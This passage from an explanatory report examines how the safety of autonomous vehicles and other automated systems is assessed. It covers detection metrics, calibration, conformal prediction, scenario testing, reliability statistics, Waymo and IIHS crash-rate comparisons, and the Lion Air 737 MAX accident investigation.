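where w is the closing speed, R is the distance and t is the delay before braking. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 m/s with a delay of 0.5 seconds. If the software detects the lorry at 80 metres, the car has to brake at 2.9 m/s². At 40 metres it needs 6.7 m/s², and at 30 metres it needs 10 m/s², which is about the limit on a dry road. Missing the lorry at 100 metres therefore does no harm if the software detects it by 80, while missing it until 30 metres will probably cause a crash.

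Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of detection errors in two driving datasets fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. They measure a false detection by the unnecessary braking it would cause. In one case, a phantom object stayed about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, which would have slowed the car by 26 km/h. They calculated these results from recordings and don't consider them a substitute for closed-loop tests.

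Conversely, a detector can get a poor score for an error that doesn't matter. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a rural scene with only two objects, one of them too far away to affect safety. Detectors scored badly on that scene largely because they rarely found the distant object.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) were the first to directly measure the link between detection scores and driving, in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight lidar detectors and saved each one halfway through training and at the end. They then put each of the 16 resulting versions into the same driving system and ran it on 36 simulated routes in heavy traffic. Detectors with higher average precision had fewer collisions, and the strength of the correlation was 0.90. Giving nearby objects more weight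 raised it to 0.96.

A detection score is a reasonable way to weed out bad detectors, especially since it takes about four minutes to calculate, while the simulated drives took three days per detector. It is probably less useful for choosing between two good ones. Half of the 16 detectors tested were only half trained, and a wide range of quality makes a strong correlation easier to find. All 16 also worked with the same planning software, so the correlation may not hold with other software.

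In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.70 between average precision and collisions in simulation, so average precision accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates. The correlation was 0.93 for their own score, which penalises a detector for placing an object too far away or failing to cover the side that faces the car. They also retrained a driving model to put more weight on these errors. On recorded data, the share of its planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so anyone choosing between the two versions by that score would have picked the one with more collisions.

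### What a confidence score means

A detector gives each object it reports a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the software that controls braking uses that score as a probability, the score has to be calibrated, which means that 90% of detections scored 0.9 are real.

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.9, and 700 of them are right. The true frequency is 0.7, so the detector is overconfident by 0.2. Software that treats the scores as probabilities will estimate that 100 of the detections are false, when 300 are.

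The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers group the detections into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share that are right in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share right − average score|

Here n is the number of detections in a bin and N is the total. If the same detector gives another 1,000 detections a score of 0.6, and 600 of them are right, that bin has no gap. The ECE is then ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1.

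Like accuracy, calibration can be good on average but poor in fog. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 to 900 detections in clear air and 100 in fog, and 830 of the clear-air detections and 70 of the fog detections are correct. In total, 900 of the 1,000 are correct, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though the detector is overconfident by 0.2 in fog.

The ECE also ignores objects that the detector misses, because they have no score. A detector that found one lorry in ten could have an ECE of zero. Mahin and colleagues found that YOLO11m's calibration was slightly better at night than in clear conditions, with an ECE of 0.014 compared with 0.021, even though its average precision fell by more than half. Another detector, DETR, was badly calibrated in clear conditions, with an ECE of 0.44, and worse at night, with an ECE of 0.58.

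### What recalibration repairs

Engineers can recalibrate a detector without retraining it. They run it on labelled data that wasn't used to train it, compare its scores with how often it is right, and work out a correction. In the example above, the correction would turn a score of 0.9 into 0.7.

A correction to confidence scores that works in one set of conditions may not work in another. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) worked out corrections using data from ordinary city driving, then tested them on more ordinary city driving and on data with ten kinds of artificial corruption. They also tested a version that changes the correction when the network's internal representation of an object is unlike those from its training. The table shows the calibration errors.

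| Detector | Correction | Ordinary data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera | Standard | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Camera | Adjusted for unfamiliar objects | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Lidar | None | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar | Standard | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Lidar | Adjusted for unfamiliar objects | 1.8% | 6.9% |

The standard correction still helped on corrupted data, but the remaining error was two to four times as large as on ordinary data. Adjusting for unfamiliar objects made little difference on the corrupted data. It helped more with a camera detector that was trained and corrected in Boston and tested in Singapore, reducing the error from 5.1% to 3.6%.

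Recalibration changes the confidence scores but doesn't help a detector find more objects, and the standard corrections left the detectors' accuracy almost unchanged. If a lorry appears as a faint grey shape and the detector gives it a score of 0.9, correcting the score to 0.7 gives the planning software a better estimate of the risk. Recalibration can't help if the detector doesn't report the lorry, because there is no score to correct.

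### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single answer into a range, or a set of possible answers, that contains the truth at least as often as the designer chooses. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the designer wants a range that is right at least 90% of the time. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, describe the method, which works like this for 99 test cases:

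1. Set aside 99 cases with known distances that played no part in training.
2. Calculate how far the network's estimate is from the true distance in each case.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 4 metres.
4. Report every new estimate with a margin of 4 metres. An estimate of 60 metres becomes a range of 56 to 64.

If the new case is the same kind of case as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and if it is, the range contains the true distance. In general, with n cases besides the new one and a permitted failure rate of α, the margin is the error in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so the method is attractive for networks that nobody can interpret.

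The guarantee covers only what the designer applied it to. Ries and colleagues calculated ranges for each of the four coordinates that define the box around an object. With a 10% failure rate for each coordinate, up to 40% of boxes could have at least one coordinate outside its range, so the guarantee for a whole box was 60%. In practice, the ranges contained the whole box about 70% to 75% of the time. Guaranteeing that the ranges contain the whole box 90% of the time would require a failure rate of 2.5% for each coordinate, which would make the ranges wider.

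The guarantee also holds only on average. A 90% success rate could again consist of 92% in clear air and 70% in fog.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means the new case and the earlier ones could be shuffled without changing their statistical pattern. If the 99 cases come from clear air and the car then enters fog, this assumption fails. The car's errors will tend to be larger than before, and more than 10% may exceed 4 metres.

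Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, measured how much a change of conditions can reduce a classifier's reliability. They calibrated an image classifier to produce sets of labels that contained the right one 90% of the time, then tested it on images with various kinds of corruption, including artificial fog. The sets contained the right label 79% of the time with the mildest corruption, 59% with moderate corruption and 30% with the worst.

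They partly fixed this by using unlabelled images from the new conditions to give more weight to the most relevant calibration cases. Under the worst corruption, two versions of this method raised the success rate to 75% and 84%, but the average set grew from about 3 labels to 151 and 266. A set that large doesn't help in choosing an action, though its size is a useful warning that the classifier isn't working.

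A change in conditions can also make the ranges wider than necessary. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system that predicts where vehicles will go. The system was calibrated on slow traffic to be right 90% of the time, but it was right 99.8% of the time on fast traffic, because fast vehicles follow straighter paths. The paper treats this as evidence that the guarantee holds when speed changes, but the test covered only a change that made prediction easier.

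Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, applied a related method to missed objects, which a margin around detected objects can't cover. They looked for the highest confidence threshold at which a detector would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept misses below 20% in fog, rain, snow and sand, but produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. On a second dataset, meeting the same target at night produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a car to brake for each one. The car would also have to identify the weather to pick the right threshold, and the team's camera-based weather estimators couldn't isolate fog.

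Taylor and colleagues therefore propose that designers choose λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. The software then keeps a detection if its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 100, the threshold is about 1%, as in the earlier example of braking for a grey shape.

### Detecting unfamiliar data

Out-of-distribution detection software tries to recognise inputs unlike the data a network was trained on. It might flag an object if the network's confidence in every known category is low, or if the network's internal representation of the object is far from those of the training examples. This is meant to catch things the network wasn't trained to name, such as a fallen branch or an armchair on the road.

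Detection methods can also mistake ordinary things for unfamiliar ones. According to the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), methods that judge each pixel separately produce many false alarms around the edges of objects. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives examples of two earlier methods flagging tree trunks in a forest.

Researchers often set such a detector to catch 95% of unfamiliar pixels and report the share of ordinary pixels that it wrongly flags. This share varies between test sets. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method with the lowest average false-alarm rate across five benchmarks, although other methods did very well on particular ones. The share varies partly because designers have to train these detectors with stand-ins for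 unknown objects, and a real box or pallet on the road may look quite different. A maker that quotes an error rate should therefore also disclose which objects it used in the test.

Even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains an unfamiliar object, and the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of ordinary images. Only about one flag in 106 will be real. At ten images a second, the detector will raise a false flag every ten seconds on average. The car could reasonably respond by looking for the same object in the next few images or slowing down a little, but not by braking hard.

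Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. Light mist may be new to the network without causing errors, while the network may mistake a white trailer against a bright sky for ordinary sky.

### Choosing scenarios when nobody can list them all

Testers take simulated scenarios from crash reports, traffic recordings and experts' lists. They also use search programs that keep changing a scenario until the car fails. These searches find weaknesses quickly, but testers can't use the failure rate among the resulting scenarios to predict the failure rate on the road, because the program is designed to produce failures.

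Testing every combination of features is usually impractical. If testers describe a scenario by ten features, such as fog density and the position of the lorry, and each has five possible values, there are about 9.8 million combinations. At a minute each, running them all would take more than 18 years on one simulator. Covering every pair of values takes only a few dozen scenarios. These would include dense fog with a stationary lorry, but might not include that pair together with broken tail lights.

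Testers can also draw scenarios at random. If 3,000 random scenarios produce no collisions, testers can be 95% confident that the car would collide in fewer than about one in 1,000 scenarios drawn the same way. With either method, coverage depends on which features the testers included when they described the possible scenarios. If they left out smoke, running more scenarios won't reveal that the car fails in it.

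A system can meet far more varied conditions in use than it did in testing. Razin and Alexander (2024) report in *Developing AI Trust* that tests of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, before the 2003 Iraq war included a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the war, coalition forces flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features absent from the tests, and the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft.

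In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) accept that complete assurance may be impossible when a system has too many possible inputs. They discuss combining evidence from different methods, such as formal proofs and tests, so that each can corroborate the others.

### How well simulated sensors match real ones

A common way to add fog to a clear image is to blend each pixel with the colour of the fog:

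pixel in fog = T × original pixel + (1 − T) × fog colour

T is the share of light that gets through the fog, and it falls exponentially with distance. If visibility is 50 metres, T is 22% for a lorry 25 metres away and 5% for one 50 metres away. The formula assumes the fog is equally thick everywhere and leaves out water on the lens and the glow around headlights.

Artificial fog seems to resemble real fog to some extent. In a 2018 study cited by Taylor and colleagues, Sakaridis and colleagues trained a detector on images with artificial fog. Its average precision for cars in real fog rose from 30.5% to 35.3%, though the test used only 33 real images.

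A more direct check is to run the same scenario on a track and in the simulator. Suppose the software first detects a lorry at 80 metres in simulated fog but at 62 metres in equally dense fog on the track. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop before reaching the lorry is 101 km/h in the simulator and 88 km/h on the track. The tester can then correct the simulator and repeat the comparison in other conditions. Agreement in one kind of fog is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for rain or glare, because different parts of the simulator produce them.

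### Tuning to the test

Critics of standard tests say that makers learn what the tests contain and tune their systems to pass. This can happen even when the maker doesn't intend to cheat. Suppose a maker has 20 versions of its software, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 91.8% on average, purely by luck. If the maker advertises that score, it will overstate the software's accuracy.

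Tuning a car to a test can benefit drivers, for example when makers improve braking in fog because the test requires it. It is a problem when the improvement only works in the test, for example when the software recognises the dummy lorry used on a particular track.

One remedy is a hidden test, in which an independent body keeps the test data secret and runs the software itself. The lucky version in the example would then score about 90% on new images. The body has to limit the number of attempts, because each score reveals something about the test. Outsiders also can't check the quality of a secret test, though the body can publish old tests once it has replaced them.

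Testers can also randomise the test conditions. If every car faces a lorry in the middle of the lane at 60 km/h with 50 metres of visibility, a maker can tune its car for exactly those conditions. If the testers draw the speed, the visibility and the lorry's position at random on the day, the car has to cope with the whole range. Using the same random draws for every car keeps the comparison fair. A maker can still tune to the published range, so testers should occasionally go outside it.

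Neither remedy works if the software can recognise that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Measurements on ordinary roads, where the software didn't detect a test, helped regulators expose the deception.

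## Reading the record of systems in use

Ordinary driving is harder to cheat than an official test, because there is no separate test for the software to recognise. It also includes situations that no tester thought of. But serious crashes are rare, so a record may need to cover hundreds of millions of miles before it says much about them. (The sources here use miles, each about 1.6 km.)

### How much a clean record supports

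Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, and every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of no deaths in n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−r × n). That chance is 5% when r × n is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the fleet would therefore have less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a death, and statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

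The rule applies to any machine. An air-defence system that has made 60 decisions without a mistake could still be wrong up to 5% of the time. This upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n after one mistake and 6.3/n after two, where n is the number of decisions.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so matching the human injury rate would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

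These figures are best cases, because they assume a perfect record and only show that the cars are no worse than people. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement, according to Kalra and Paddock. If the true rate were half the human rate, between 1 and 2 billion miles would be enough.

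Kalra and Paddock concluded that makers can't establish safety by test-driving alone before they sell the cars. Fleets have since grown, and Waymo's driverless taxis now cover more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), so they drive 275 million miles in about 16 months. But they drive those miles with passengers, on public roads, after regulators have let them operate. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many of the cars were on the road.

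### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation sets much harder targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would average 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing ten copies continuously would wait about 114,000 years, on average, for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years.

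A target of one failure per billion hours isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

Engineers can fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward, but reaching the target this way can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli projected the trend from an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

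Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in tests of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

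A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. To rule this out by testing alone, engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, which means that much of the earlier record no longer counts. Littlewood and Strigini add that a reliability figure applies only to a program in a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another.

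Cars are easier to assess than aircraft. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, the US road death rate is about one per 3 million hours of driving, which is hundreds of times less demanding than one per billion hours. A large fleet can therefore produce useful evidence about road deaths, although no practical test could produce comparable evidence for flight-control software.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

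Engineers usually already have evidence from design reviews, proofs and simulations. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with a driving record by starting with a probability based on the evidence and updating it as the miles accumulate. But the usual version requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. When the record contains few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of those probabilities that nobody can justify.

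Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this problem with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the least favourable probabilities that fit them.

In their example, the maker's goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, with 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. She wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. In the least favourable case, the car either only just meets its goal or is only just worse than a human driver, because a clean record does least to separate those two possibilities. The odds that the car is safe enough are then

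odds after = odds before × e^((p − ε) × n)

where p is the human death rate, ε is the goal and n is the number of miles without a death. The odds have to rise from 9 to 1 (90%) to 19 to 1 (95%), a factor of 2.1, and that takes 69 million miles. The table shows how the answer changes with the assessor's initial confidence and after a single death.

| Confidence before road testing | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
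|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |

An assessor who starts with even odds needs almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The last row requires fewer miles because the assessor starts at 90% and the road test adds only the final five percentage points. That reduction is valid only if the assessor can justify the initial 90%.

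Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on simple safety monitors, which engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how similar systems have performed. That is sensible, but the initial confidence should be much lower than 90% if the monitor uses the same fogged sensors as the network it checks.

The figures for one death come from the same method and use Zhao and colleagues' assumption that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Under that assumption, a car that meets its goal might be almost perfect, so even one death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the goal. The resulting figures are probably too pessimistic. If the assessor could show that no car does better than the goal itself, the 1.56 billion miles would fall to about 500 million.

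### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo (2026) announced in September that its cars had prevented an estimated 841 injury-causing crashes. Its data page covers 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. A table on the page gives the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
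|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires of driverless-car operators. For the human benchmark, it uses police-reported crashes and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury benchmark because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police.

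Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths. It says its cars haven't driven far enough for a significant result. It includes deaths in all three rows of the table.

### The Insurance Institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). NHTSA's reports include many trivial bumps, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving all companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept the crashes where the answer was clearly yes or in doubt, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars.

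| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The two rates weight the cities differently, since Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the overall human rate to about 3.8, so the choice of weighting makes little difference.

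In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have averaged 1.9. With so few crashes, the true Waymo rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, and one crash fewer would have put Waymo 48% below human drivers. The early result was almost certainly due to chance, since Waymo has now driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 0.52 injury crashes per million there, against a benchmark of 3.25.

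The types of crash give some information about the cars' errors. Driverless Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, so they seem to miss few vehicles ahead. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars only 40% less often, and that difference could be due to chance. Needless braking can cause such crashes, so it may explain the smaller improvement, but the crash counts don't show how often the cars braked needlessly.

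No deaths occurred in Waymo's 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence that it is safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the four cities had 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million. At that rate, a fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is still only about six, so a count of three could easily be luck.

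IIHS president David Harkey described Waymo's cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study relies on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions, so it isn't fully independent of the company.

### What the cars are compared with

The choice of human benchmark can matter more than the cars' own record. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes raises 1.27 only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its taxis operate. The mileage data also contributed to the gap, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the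 2024 figures for San Francisco.

Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, 90% below Waymo's own benchmark but only 47% below the other benchmark. Adjusting for crowded streets, as Waymo does, is reasonable in principle because they are riskier, and the company publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation. But Waymo chose the model, and the result is sensitive to that choice. Both benchmarks support the conclusion that the cars crash less than people do there, but they don't establish a precise percentage.

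Both comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This is the right benchmark for estimating how the cars affect a city's crashes. A careful driver deciding whether to ride in one should compare it with herself. If she has half the average injury-crash rate, a car that has 82% fewer such crashes than average has 64% fewer than she does. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It did compare its insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent models driven by people, which have better safety equipment than older cars. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than those models and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

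Unreported crashes can reverse the result. In the IIHS data, driverless Waymo cars had 372 reported crashes of any severity, or 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that rate with the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers would make Waymo look 83% worse, because Waymo has to report minor scrapes that people usually don't. The correction for unreported injury crashes favours Waymo, but without it the reduction is still 74%, compared with 82%.

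Another mistake is to compare a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes. Waymo reports that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts its own vehicles, so comparing it with the first figure instead of the second makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it should.

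Empty cars also distort injury comparisons. Of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside. If crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, the number with a known or possible injury would have been about 29 instead of 21. The airbag figures don't have this problem because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and they show the same 82% reduction.

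Neither comparison includes freeways, and Waymo's cities get hardly any snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. San Francisco is often foggy, so Waymo's cars must have driven many miles in fog, but neither source counts those miles, so we can't calculate a crash rate for fog from either one.

Crash counts leave out some harms, such as a driverless car blocking an ambulance. If a driverless car stops suddenly and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, Waymo excludes the crash from its comparison because nothing touched its car. It does this to match police data, which also leave out vehicles that weren't touched, but this means the harm goes uncounted for both Waymo and human drivers. Driverless cars could also increase traffic. If the 82% figure is right, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles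 for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased, though this ignores any effect of congestion on other drivers.

### Records that makers choose to publish

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage and the others release little or none. Their sample includes 41 fairly serious crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether Cruise's crash rate was high. Companies with good records have more reason to publish them, so published records probably make driverless cars in general look safer than they are. Companies also redacted nearly all the crash descriptions, some of them entirely.

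A maker can mislead people with accurate figures by choosing a favourable comparison. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 4 on city streets, and drive the same distance on each, for an average of 2.5. A driver-assistance system that makes no difference to safety, but is used on motorways for 90% of its miles, will have a rate of 1.3. Its maker could truthfully advertise 48% fewer crashes than the average driver. To detect this, a regulator needs the mileage on each type of road. It also needs to know when the human took over, because a crash that the driver prevents by grabbing the wheel doesn't appear in the system's crash record.

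Handovers are much more common than crashes, which makes them a tempting measure. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's handovers and found that such models could help in planning tests. In the later study, Zhao and colleagues argue against extrapolating the trend to support safety claims. Handovers may become rarer because the car is improving, but also because it has become worse at recognising trouble or its test drivers have become slower to step in.

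### Whether a good record makes inspection unnecessary

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analysed Waymo's data from nearly 100 million miles of driving. He found 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than among human drivers on the same roads, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). Waymo says some medical professionals consider its record a public health breakthrough.

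Someone could go further and argue that such a record makes it unnecessary to examine the sensors or the software. People care about harm, and a crash count measures it directly. Any weakness that matters will eventually cause crashes, while inspectors may spend months on weaknesses that never do. Delay also does harm. Waymo's figures imply that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, have about 12 fewer injury crashes a week than people would have over the same miles.

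This argument is good when the harms are fairly common and the system is used in the conditions that produced the record. Unlike an inspection, it also covers faults that nobody thought to look for.

Safety in new conditions is harder to judge. An overall crash rate can hide danger in fog, just as overall test accuracy can. If 1% of Waymo's miles were in fog, and its cars had 10 injury crashes per million miles there, nearly three times the human benchmark, those crashes would add only 0.1 per million miles to the overall rate. For injuries, a separate record for the new conditions can provide enough evidence fairly quickly. If a fleet drives 800,000 miles in a new city or in fog without an injury crash, we can be 95% confident that its rate there is below 3.77 per million miles. But the old record doesn't help much in deciding whether to let the fleet drive those miles.

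Rare harms take much longer to show up. After 271 million miles, a kind of event that has never happened could still occur as often as 1.1 times per 100 million miles, or about twice a year at the fleet's current mileage. The calculation assumes that the risk on each mile is independent of the others, but a faulty update or a cyberattack could affect thousands of cars on the same day. A fleet can build up an excellent record before its first such failure.

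Software updates weaken the argument most, because they happen so often. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. If it releases a new version every six weeks, the fleet drives about 24 million miles on each one and, at its usual rate, has about 16 injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, the increase would be fairly clear by the end of the six weeks, but only after about 16 extra injury crashes. Even human drivers would be expected to have only about half a fatal crash over that distance, so the record of a single version provides almost no evidence about its rate of fatal crashes.

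How far the old record applies to the new version depends on how confident the assessor is that the update did not make the system less safe. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for their 95% claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

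That confidence has to come from evidence other than the new version's record, such as a review of the changes, sensor tests or simulations. Raising it from 80% to 99% would save about 150 million miles of driving, or nine months for Waymo's whole fleet. Inspection is therefore most valuable just after a change, and becomes less valuable as the new version builds its own record.

Waymo uses an assurance case and a set of acceptance tests to decide whether a new release is safe enough to deploy, and later uses crash data to check that the process worked. A passenger in Phoenix can reasonably rely on the crash record without knowing anything about the sensors or the network, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the same cars on snowy freeways can't, because there is no such record for those conditions.

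## What accident investigations show about each stage

A regulator with no crash records from snowy freeways can still study how other machines have failed. Crash counts show how often a system does harm but rarely show why. Investigators reconstruct individual accidents from recorded data, wreckage and interviews, and can often tell whether the sensors, the software or the response went wrong.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft, ship and some road accidents. It names a probable cause and recommends changes, but it doesn't assign blame and can't enforce its recommendations. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which probably makes companies more willing to cooperate.

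### Inputs that were wrong but plausible

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX had an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, became too steep. Beyond a certain angle, wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

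*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), shows that the two sensors already differed by about 21 degrees during the take-off run. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain held altitude by countering it with the electric trim, which adjusts the tail. He then handed control to the first officer, who didn't trim enough. The force on the control column reached 46 kg, and the aircraft was still descending.

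A different crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the electric trim, which also stopped MCAS, and flew by hand to their destination. But the captain's log entry didn't mention switching off the trim or the continuous stall warning, so the mechanics and the next crew had no record of either.

An alert that the sensors disagreed would probably have led the mechanics to the fault. Boeing's certified design included this alert on every MAX, but the installed software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air hadn't chosen. Boeing had discovered the mistake after the MAX entered service, decided it wasn't a safety issue and left the correction for the next display software update.

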